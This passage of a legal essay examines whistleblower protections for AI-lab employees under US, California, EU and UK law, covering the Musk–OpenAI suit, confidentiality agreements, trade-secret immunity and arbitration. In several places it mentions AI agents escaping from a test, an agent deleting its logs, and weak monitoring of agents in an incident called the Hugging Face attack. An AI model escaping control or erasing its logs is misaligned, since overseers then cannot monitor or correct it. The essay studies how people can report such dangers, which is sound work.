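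On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, a document outsiders submit to help a court with a case. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted it for them. In the brief, they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). The twelve included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and Rosemary Campbell, who had worked on safety (Slashdot, *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition*).

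Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief on 1 May. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), she explained that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a legal claim, so more facts from the employees could not affect the decision. Their information could have been relevant later in the case, in a different form.

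In the same order, she dismissed Musk's attempt to sue on OpenAI's behalf because he lacked standing. She also dismissed his false-advertising claim because he could not have relied on public statements he had helped write. His claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust survived, but it depended on his donations. An employee who had given the company only her work would have had trouble getting a similar claim past dismissal.

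Before the trial, the judge ruled on which evidence about safety the jury could hear (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). She excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left because they were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. She allowed Stuart Russell, a researcher who had endorsed the 2024 open letter, to testify about the risks of AI and companies' incentives to pursue it anyway. But she excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, partly because he had cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, which a former employee knows more about than any outside expert.

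Campbell testified before the jury in person on 7 May 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and was one of three witnesses that day who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. She spoke under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her, which they could not have done if she had made her claims only in a brief or a post.

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court never ruled on whether the company had neglected safety, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers made clear early in the trial that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. On 18 May, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Winning everything he asked for would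 have moved more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit and removed Altman from his job, but no one had asked the court to make a particular model safer.

Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack is more promising for such testimony because it centers on OpenAI's control of its agents. An employee who had warned about monitoring could testify about what she told executives and when. She would still have no say over which claims Bonta pursues, and a settlement could end the case before she was called as a witness.

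## Other authorities and the public: Congress, attorneys general, the EU and the UK

An employee with evidence of a danger can take it to Congress, a state attorney general or a journalist at any time, whatever a regulator has done with it. None of them has to act on it, and American law protects her for telling only some of them.

### Congress

Even when a company has broken no law, a congressional committee can question its executives in public, subpoena documents and press an agency to explain why it has done nothing. The committee can't order the company to stop a test or reinstate a fired worker.

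In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed that year's open letter, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. As a former employee, he could not be fired for testifying. Grassley's bill, introduced eight months later, proposed to protect workers who report such lapses. The testimony may have helped, but there is no evidence that it caused the bill.

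Whether the law protects an employee for talking to Congress depends on which whistleblower statute covers her employer and the subject of her report, because each statute has its own list of who can receive a protected report.

| Law | Member of Congress | State attorney general | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Protected | Not protected, because the agency must be federal | Not protected |
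| Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Protected | Arguably protected, as a law enforcement agency | Not protected |
| California Labor Code 1107.1 (SB 53) | Doubtful | Protected, if it is California's | Not protected |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected if she gives evidence to an inquiry or hearing | Protected | Not protected |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
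| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Protected | Probably protected | Not protected |

She also has little control over what happens to her information, and she depends on the office she chooses to keep her name private. The Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued over what they say in its proceedings, so a senator could read her memo aloud at a hearing without legal risk.

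### State attorneys general

An attorney general can do more about the danger. The office can demand documents before it sues, and it can ask a judge for an injunction under general laws such as public nuisance law. California's attorney general also enforces SB 53's safety duties. If one office isn't interested, the employee can try another, because many states usually have jurisdiction over a developer that sells its models nationwide.

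An employee's choice of office affects her protection, though. The only attorney general SB 53 names is California's, so an evaluator in San Francisco who reported a lawful but catastrophic danger to New York's attorney general could find that the act did not protect her. An Alphabet employee who told California's attorney general that the company had misled investors might have a claim under state law, but she would have none under the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley. She could solve that problem by sending the same letter to the SEC on the same day.

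The attorneys general of California and Delaware have an extra reason to listen to OpenAI employees. In October 2025 they let the company restructure in return for written commitments, including one that a safety committee of its nonprofit's board could halt the release of a model. An employee who knew that managers were ignoring the committee could take the evidence to either office. But breaking a commitment to an attorney general does not necessarily break the law, so her report might not be covered by laws that protect only reports of legal violations.

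### The press, and what happened to two Boeing auditors

Publicity can work faster than any official. Press coverage made OpenAI back down over Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, though no agency had ordered it to. But people who give information to the press take a much larger risk than those who report to officials. Boeing fired two auditors who had given information to a newspaper.

In January 2007, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined a Boeing team that checked the computer controls behind the company's financial reports, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires. Within weeks they were complaining to managers. They believed the company was pressing auditors to rate the controls as effective, and that outside contractors were both designing and auditing the controls. A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left them messages in April. Neumann talked to her in May, when she came to his home. In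 July, after a poor performance review, Tides sent her a series of internal e-mails from his Boeing computer.

Boeing suspected a leak before the article appeared and was already monitoring both men's computers and e-mail accounts. It fired them that autumn for releasing company information without approval. They complained to OSHA in December 2007. More than nine months later, the agency acknowledged that they could go to court under the kick-out provision.

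The auditors lost in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, where Silverman (2011) wrote for the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit that this part of Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or others in the company with authority over the misconduct. The auditors had pointed out that the act also covers an employee who causes information to be provided to those recipients, and that a newspaper story may well reach a regulator. The judges replied that this reading would protect a report to practically anyone. They contrasted the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers "any disclosure" by a government worker and which courts have applied to leaks to reporters, wording that Congress could have used for private companies but did not.

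The ruling binds federal courts in California, and they would probably read the pending AI bill's list of recipients the same way.

On the other side of the argument, Whistleblowers Blog's *NWC files brief arguing that SOX protects disclosures to the media* describes how courts and the Labor Department came to protect workers who raised safety concerns through the press, under laws that Congress began passing in the 1970s. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), for example, a federal court in Kansas held that Section 11(c) protected a worker who had spoken to a newspaper about conditions at his workplace. The advocacy group that filed the Boeing brief also argued that another clause of Sarbanes-Oxley might cover disclosures to the press. Silverman declined to consider that argument because the auditors had not raised it. The question therefore remains open, but few lawyers would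 advise a client to rely on this argument.

Tides and Neumann first complained to managers, which the act protects, but those complaints did not excuse their later disclosures to a reporter. An AI employee in their position who wants to take her concerns outside the company should write to an agency or a member of Congress before she answers a reporter, and keep a record that she did.

### The European answer to inaction

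*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, makes publication the last step in a timed procedure. Suppose an evaluator in a developer's Dublin office learns that the company is breaking a safety rule the Directive covers.

1. She reports the breach inside the company or goes straight to a national authority. Governments have to encourage internal reports where these are likely to work, but she can skip this stage.
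2. Whoever receives the report has seven days to acknowledge it.
3. The company has three months from the acknowledgment to tell her what it has done or plans to do. An authority also has three months, or six in "duly justified cases".
4. If nobody has taken appropriate action by then, Article 15 lets her go public and keep her protection. If she has told only her company, she must try the authority first.

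She can publish at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if going to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would be unlikely to succeed, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

If such a law had covered the two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring, and they had written to an authority on 1 April 2026, they could have gone to a newspaper around 9 July, days before the Hugging Face attack. An authority with a good reason to take six months could have made them wait until October. They might also have published in April by arguing that agents escaping from a test were an imminent danger.

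When there is a delay, the American kick-out provision lets the employee sue over retaliation, while the Directive lets her publish what she knows about the danger. A European retaliation claim does not need a kick-out provision because the Directive does not make her take the claim to an agency and wait.

The two systems also define inaction differently. A kick-out provision usually depends only on whether the agency decided in time, while Article 15 depends on whether the action was appropriate, so a prompt but empty reply might still leave the employee free to publish. According to the Directive's preamble, the test is objective and relates to the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach. If an authority investigates an employee's report for three months and wrongly concludes that there was no breach, she can't know before publishing whether a court would consider that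 response appropriate, so she would be risking her career.

Publishing doesn't oblige anyone to fix the danger either. A company can wait out bad press, but it must obey an injunction. Few American employees can get an injunction against a dangerous model, though, and a front-page story at least reaches the customers, investors and politicians who can put pressure on the company.

Under the Directive, if the company punishes her, she has to show the court that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the two are connected, and the company has to prove that it had justified grounds. Member states must provide full compensation and access to interim relief. The protection also covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and colleagues who suffer because of their connection to her, a much wider group than SB 53's covered employees. To be protected, she needs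 reasonable grounds to believe her information was true, and anyone who knowingly reports something false faces penalties.

Much of this depends on national law, because the Directive sets out what governments must enact. They had until 17 December 2021, and most were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five countries for the delay, Germany the most, at €34 million. Every member state had passed a law by the end of 2024, but a European Commission review in July 2024 found gaps, including in the exemptions from liability that whistleblowers are supposed to have.

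Some countries go further than the Directive. Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters, also protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. A worker dismissed there for a protected disclosure has 21 days to ask a court for interim relief.

### How the Directive applies to the AI Act

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Directive to people who report infringements of the act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, the general start date in the amended timetable reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The AI Omnibus, an EU regulation that amended the act in July 2026, did not change Article 87.

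Some national whistleblower laws may still not clearly cover reports about the AI Act. The Directive lists the EU laws it covers in an annex. Legislators have added several newer laws to the annex but had not added the AI Act by the end of 2024. Article 87 is supposed to make that addition unnecessary, but if a country copied the annex into its own law and never updated the list, a company there could argue that national law does not cover AI Act reports. A court should interpret the law in line with Article 87 where the wording allows, and many reports would also fit an existing category such as product safety. The number of countries that have updated their lists is unconfirmed.

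The Omnibus had a larger effect on what an employee can report. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a company's failure to meet those duties isn't a breach.

Separate rules already apply to frontier models. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. These duties are broad, so an employee can often describe a danger as a breach, which she could seldom do under American federal law. Under the Directive, conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it is technically lawful.

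It is less clear whether the AI Act covers testing before release. Article 2(8), in the copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. A developer would argue that this exclusion covers poor monitoring of an unreleased model. The Commission takes the view in its guidelines that the systemic-risk duties begin with a model's main training run, which favors the employee, but the guidelines don't bind courts. Even if she is wrong about the exclusion, she is protected if she reasonably believed that the act applied.

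### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. In November 2025 it opened an online channel for people who work for or with AI providers. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, calls the channel the first of its kind in the world. AIWI had advised the Office on the channel's policies, so its praise isn't wholly independent. AIWI also acknowledged that outsiders could not yet verify the confidentiality promises.

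*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within fourteen whether it can handle the case. The Office then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The AI Office set these deadlines for itself. The Directive's deadlines apply to a "competent authority", which it defines as a national authority. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to a national authority, but it does not oblige the AI Office to reply.

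The gap may affect her right to publish. Article 15 refers to reports made through the national channels, and it is unclear whether three months without a response from the AI Office would count. A cautious employee would send the same report to her national authority, so that the Directive's response period certainly starts. If that authority has no power over the model, it must pass the report to one that does and tell her it has done so.

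Another advantage of involving a national authority is that, since the Omnibus, it can demand an answer from the AI Office. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that such a system breaks the AI Act, it can ask the Office to assess it. The Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers, or explain why not. The reply goes to the national government, so the employee may never see it. Anyone can also file a complaint through a separate channel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, the Office tells complainants if a matter is outside its remit.

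If the Office decides to act, it can do far more about AI than any American agency currently can. For the systems it supervises, it can demand access, inspect company premises inside the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. Under other parts of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

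An employee in San Francisco can use the tool too, but AIWI warns that she gets no European protection from retaliation unless EU law governs her contract. American law wouldn't protect her either, because SB 53, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank don't list a European office as a recipient, so her employer could fire her for the report. She would have to depend on anonymity or make a separate report to an American body that a statute lists.

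The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for its use, and no public case appears to have started with a report through it. Use of an anonymous channel might not become public in its first year. The Directive requires governments to send the Commission annual statistics, if available, on reports to national authorities, but that duty doesn't extend to the AI Office.

### British law and the seven-day limit

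Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline, so their London staff rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998.

British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that her report is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered", even if the company has broken no law. The word "likely" may be an obstacle for AI researchers. In *Kraus v. Penta* (2003), which concerned another part of the same section, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. A tester who thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster might not meet that standard, although most people would want her to report the risk.

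An AI-lab employee in the UK can always report to her employer. Outside the company, the easiest route is to a prescribed person, a body that ministers have listed for a particular subject. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls under that body's subject and that her information is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive for dangers from work and the Information Commissioner for misuse of personal data. It also includes Members of Parliament, but only for subjects that another listed body covers.

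No listed body appears to focus on frontier AI. The government's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models and has staff who would understand a technical warning, but it is not a regulator and does not seem to be on the list. Ministers could add it by order, without a new act of Parliament.

British law also allows a worker to go to the press, on conditions similar to the Directive's. She can do so if she has already told her employer or a prescribed person, or if she reasonably expects retaliation or a cover-up. She must not be acting for personal gain, and publishing must be reasonable in the circumstances. A tribunal considers, among other things, what the employer or regulator did after an earlier report. If the failure is "exceptionally serious", she can go public without telling anyone first, but the tribunal must still find her choice reasonable. Unlike the Directive, British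 law sets no deadline for a response to her report, so she can't be sure when it becomes safe to publish.

The most distinctive British protection is interim relief. If a developer dismisses an evaluator for a protected disclosure on Monday 5 October, she has until Monday 12 October to ask an employment tribunal for a temporary order. The tribunal decides as soon as it can, normally on written evidence. If she succeeds and the company won't take her back, it must keep paying her until the case ends, and she keeps the money even if she loses. An American worker waiting for day 180 has no similar relief unless OSHA's investigators find for her before then.

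An interim relief order is hard to win. The employee must show that she is likely to prove that her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal, which is stricter than the American test, where it need only be a contributing factor. In *Taplin v. Shippam* (1978), the appeal tribunal read "likely" as "a pretty good chance" of success, and later rulings put that well above 51%. Only employees who have lost their jobs can get the order, so it doesn't help contractors or employees moved off safety work. There appears to be no regularly published figure for how often tribunals grant it.

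Campaigners want an independent Office of the Whistleblower that could set standards and help people who report wrongdoing. Members of Parliament and peers have introduced several bills to create one, but none has succeeded. It is unconfirmed whether any 2026 proposal would add a body for frontier AI to the prescribed list. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for the ordinary deadline for tribunal claims to rise from three months to six. The deadline for interim relief stays at seven days, so a dismissed evaluator could still miss it while looking for a lawyer.

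## Confidentiality, trade secrets and arbitration clauses

Most of the evidence an AI-lab employee would need belongs to her employer. She has usually promised to keep it secret, and she may have agreed to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An employee with a good claim can therefore damage it by copying the wrong file, or face a countersuit she cannot afford to fight.

### The trade-secret immunity and its gap

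The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity for some disclosures. According to the law firm Troutman, its drafters added the immunity late in the process to stop employers from threatening whistleblowers with lawsuits for trade-secret theft.

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They are also immune if they include a trade secret in a court document filed under seal, which the public can't read. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity.

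Because the immunity covers reports of a "suspected violation of law", it may not cover reports of AI dangers that break no law. Suppose the evaluator who saw an agent deleting its logs describes the company's secret monitoring system in her letter to California's attorney general. If she suspects that the deletions breach the company's published safety framework, the immunity should apply, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If she reports only a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, SB 53 still protects her from retaliation, but the company could sue her for disclosing trade secrets and argue that the immunity does not apply.

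The clause on sealed filings does not mention a violation, so she could still describe the danger in a sealed complaint. If the company has fired her, the firing is a suspected violation, which should cover what she tells her lawyer about it. But the safest course is to name a law the company may have broken, if she honestly can.

The immunity also doesn't stop the company from firing her or suing her over her confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't cover a report to a journalist or to the EU's AI Office. She may have to prove that she qualifies, too. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because nothing yet showed what he planned to do with the documents. The judge also ordered him to return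 them.

Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement they give a worker, or refer her to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can still sue her, but can't collect extra damages or lawyers' fees.

The immunity would not much help the three researchers OpenAI fired if the company's account is right. According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, they allegedly gave private information to an outside AI-safety organization, which is neither an official nor a lawyer. The statute also covers disclosures made to an official "indirectly", which might include a report that an evaluator passes on, but only if the employee meant it to reach the official.

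The researchers say they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Koch et al. (2026), in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, point out that Tomek Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had authorized what he shared, he would not need an immunity. The company replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three researchers had published, but did not say what the breach was (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

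### Copying files

An employee who describes a danger from memory takes less risk than one who copies documents to prove it. Courts have no single rule on copying, but they consistently treat employees who took a few relevant files better than those who took everything.

Mary Cafasso worked for a General Dynamics company and suspected it of cheating the government. After learning that it was eliminating her job, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data, including trade secrets and privileged legal documents. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court was willing to consider an exception for whistleblowers, but she had taken far too much to show that she reasonably needed it all.

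Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the California bank BofI, copied files and gave information to federal regulators, and the bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge in San Diego let him argue that public policy barred the bank from enforcing its confidentiality agreement against him. Five years later a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, the Sixth Circuit listed factors for courts to weigh when an employee hands over confidential documents, including how she got them, whom she gave them to, why, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy. An AI researcher can often preserve evidence without breaking policy by noting a file's name, date and location, so that an investigator can demand it later.

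It also matters whether the employee was allowed to open the file. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Under *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an employee doesn't break the main federal computer-crime law by using files she may open for a purpose her employer forbids, but she can break it by entering parts of a system that are closed to her. It is not always obvious which parts are closed. Jasmine Wang, another of the three researchers, says she accidentally opened an executive's e-mail, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Copying that e-mail, even to expose a danger, would have been much harder to defend.

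Copying confidential files can also reduce what a worker wins. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper learned during an age-discrimination suit that the employee it had fired had earlier copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court let her suit continue, but held that an employer who would have fired someone for such misconduct alone normally doesn't have to reinstate the worker, and owes back pay only up to the day it discovered the misconduct. Other laws may produce a different result, but a researcher who mainly wants her job back has a strong reason not to copy files.

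### Classified and export-controlled information

Secrecy rules are much stricter for government work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* mentions a classified AI deal between Google and the Pentagon that became public in April 2026. Some safety problems may therefore now be classified.

The Espionage Act makes it a crime to give national-defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it, and courts have not accepted a good motive as a defense. The trade-secret immunity does not help, because it covers only liability under trade-secret law. A sealed filing does not solve the problem either, because the court clerk and the employee's own lawyer may lack clearance. An employee with a clearance can normally go to the inspector general of the agency concerned. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also gives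 contractors' staff a route to the congressional intelligence committees, but they must first go to an inspector general and then follow the agency's instructions on how to contact Congress.

Even a worker who follows all these rules may not get her claim heard in court. Under the state-secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of a case if revealing it would endanger national security. In *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a CIA officer's race-discrimination suit because neither side could have argued it without exposing secrets. A retaliation claim involving a model's behavior on a classified system could be dismissed for the same reason, whatever statute it relied on.

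Export controls are less of an obstacle to a report made inside the United States. They restrict sending certain technical information abroad or sharing it with a foreign national, so an employee who tells an American official in Washington is not exporting anything. She might be exporting if she sends the same test results to the AI Office in Brussels, or to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced it would rescind the rule. Details of weapons-related tests may fall under other controls. A written account without technical details is usually safer to send abroad.

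### Agreements not to talk

Contracts can silence people even if they have never handled confidential information. A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, including criticism based on public facts.

American courts are generally unwilling to enforce either kind against someone who reports a crime to the government. But Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because workers do not know this.

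Staff at Google DeepMind in London discovered such a clause in their contracts in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over the company's military work, told the BBC that she could not in principle criticize Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had also left, published the clause and said that it lacked an exception for protected disclosures. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act nonetheless voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. An employee quoted by IBTimes UK thought the clause was probably unenforceable and concluded that it was meant "to basically intimidate people".

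Google then said it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, current staff want the clause removed from those too. They have a point, because one executive's statement is easier to reverse than a contract, and section 43J does not cover ordinary criticism of the company.

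American securities law does more than void such terms. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the commission's staff about a possible securities violation. The commission treats a restrictive agreement as a breach in itself. In its first case, in 2015, it fined the contractor KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee the form had stopped. The rule also covers private companies, and in 2023 the commission fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards.

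In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply the rule to OpenAI (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's approval before staff disclosed information to federal authorities, and made staff forfeit awards (Luskin, 2025, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy respected employees' rights and that it had changed its process, according to The Decoder.

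Grassley (2024) then asked the company how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities, how often it had agreed, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). No public enforcement action appears to have followed, but the commission usually keeps its investigations confidential and generally has five years to seek a penalty, so this doesn't show that it found nothing. OpenAI seems to have changed its contracts in response to publicity, before any regulator made it do so.

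The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, and a worker can't enforce it herself. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to write a version for AI, because the pending federal bills would make silencing agreements unenforceable against someone who has already spoken but would not punish a company for imposing them. SB 53 goes further by forbidding a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A court would have to decide whether a vague clause that only frightens an employee "prevents" disclosure.

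### What the companies' own policies allow

OpenAI has published the fullest whistleblowing policy of any frontier developer. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first. The policy names Congress and the SEC among these authorities, and says staff can use the California attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The policy applies to contractors as well as employees.

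OpenAI's policy could help fill the gap in the trade-secret immunity. Trade-secret law generally penalizes disclosure without the owner's consent, and an OpenAI evaluator who told the attorney general about a danger that broke no law could argue that the policy gave the company's consent. The company could reply that it had agreed to let her report a concern, not reveal the secret behind it. OpenAI (2026) says in its introduction to the policy that confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures".

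The policy is stricter about documents and private channels. It lists taking documents outside the company's IT system as theft, "unless protected by law", and media leaks as misconduct. The 2024 version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* said that the company did not prohibit anyone from giving agencies "documents or other information". The 2026 section on outside reports doesn't repeat those words. The exception for conduct protected by law may have the same effect, but an employee would now need a lawyer to tell her what it covers.

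The 2026 policy also treats "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" as a security violation, which is relevant to the researchers' Signal messages. The policy's list of outside authorities does not include private evaluators. Three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. His freedom to criticize the company in public did not extend to sharing its information.

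AIWI, the whistleblower support group, had reviewed the previous policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new policy significantly or partly addresses 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. But the new policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, or establish that workers could enforce its ban on retaliation. A typical American employment contract lets the company dismiss people at will, which makes it hard to sue over a promise in a policy. An employee should therefore treat the policy as useful evidence of what OpenAI permitted, and rely on a statute for protection.

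Other companies have published less. According to AIWI, Anthropic's public policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety commitments, and leaves other misconduct to documents it had not released. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said the company never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity and that anyone who signed one is free to say so. Google DeepMind had no public policy in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and AIWI found none from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta in January 2026. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three has published one since. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an undated comparison of six developers, found that none had published results showing how well its reporting system worked.

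Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. That worry is reasonable for leaks to the press but weaker for confidential reports to officials, which federal trade-secret law already allows when they concern a suspected violation of law.

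### Claims that go to a private arbitrator

An employee who has signed an arbitration agreement may never get before a judge. The case goes instead to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker normally paid by the employer in these cases. There is no jury, hearings are private, and courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes about the law. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, which matters to someone without a salary, but an unpublished ruling does little to warn other employees or the public.

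Whether she can avoid it depends on the statute she sues under.

| Retaliation claim | Can an earlier arbitration agreement keep it out of court? |
|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No |
| Anti-Money Laundering Act | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Yes, according to two federal appeals courts |
| Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Unclear, because it bans waivers of rights but doesn't mention arbitration |
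| SB 53 and other state whistleblower laws | Usually yes |

The Dodd-Frank Act added the arbitration ban to Sarbanes-Oxley, but not to its own section on retaliation against people who report to the SEC. The Third Circuit in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and the Second Circuit in *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019) therefore sent such claims to arbitration. An employee of a public company who qualifies under both laws might have to argue one claim in court and the other in private arbitration.

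### Why California cannot simply exempt SB 53

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on the same terms as other contracts. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley, but states cannot. In *Perry v. Thomas* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the Arbitration Act overrode a section of California's Labor Code that let workers sue for unpaid wages even if they had agreed to arbitrate.

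California tried a less direct method in AB 51, a 2019 law that barred employers from requiring workers to give up their right to sue under the Labor Code to get or keep a job. The law left signed arbitration agreements valid to avoid a conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, so an employer could commit a crime by requiring an agreement that a court would enforce.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked AB 51 by two votes to one. The majority held that the Federal Arbitration Act bars a state from punishing employers for proposing arbitration agreements, even if the state enforces those agreements once they are signed. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is in the Labor Code, so AB 51 would have protected the evaluator's right to sue. After *Bonta*, a similar clause in SB 53 would almost certainly fail too.

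SB 53 contains no such clause. The evaluator could point out that the act provides for "a civil action" and bans contracts that prevent disclosures. But an agreement to arbitrate retaliation claims doesn't prevent her from reporting a danger, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. If a court decided that the ban did cover arbitration agreements, the company would cite *Perry*.

An employee who signed an arbitration agreement still has the defenses that apply to any contract. Under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), California courts enforce an employer's arbitration agreement over rights like those in SB 53 only if it provides a neutral arbitrator, enough access to evidence, a written decision and every remedy a court could give. The employer must also pay any costs unique to arbitration. SB 53's contributing-factor test and its provision for attorney's fees should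 therefore also apply in arbitration.

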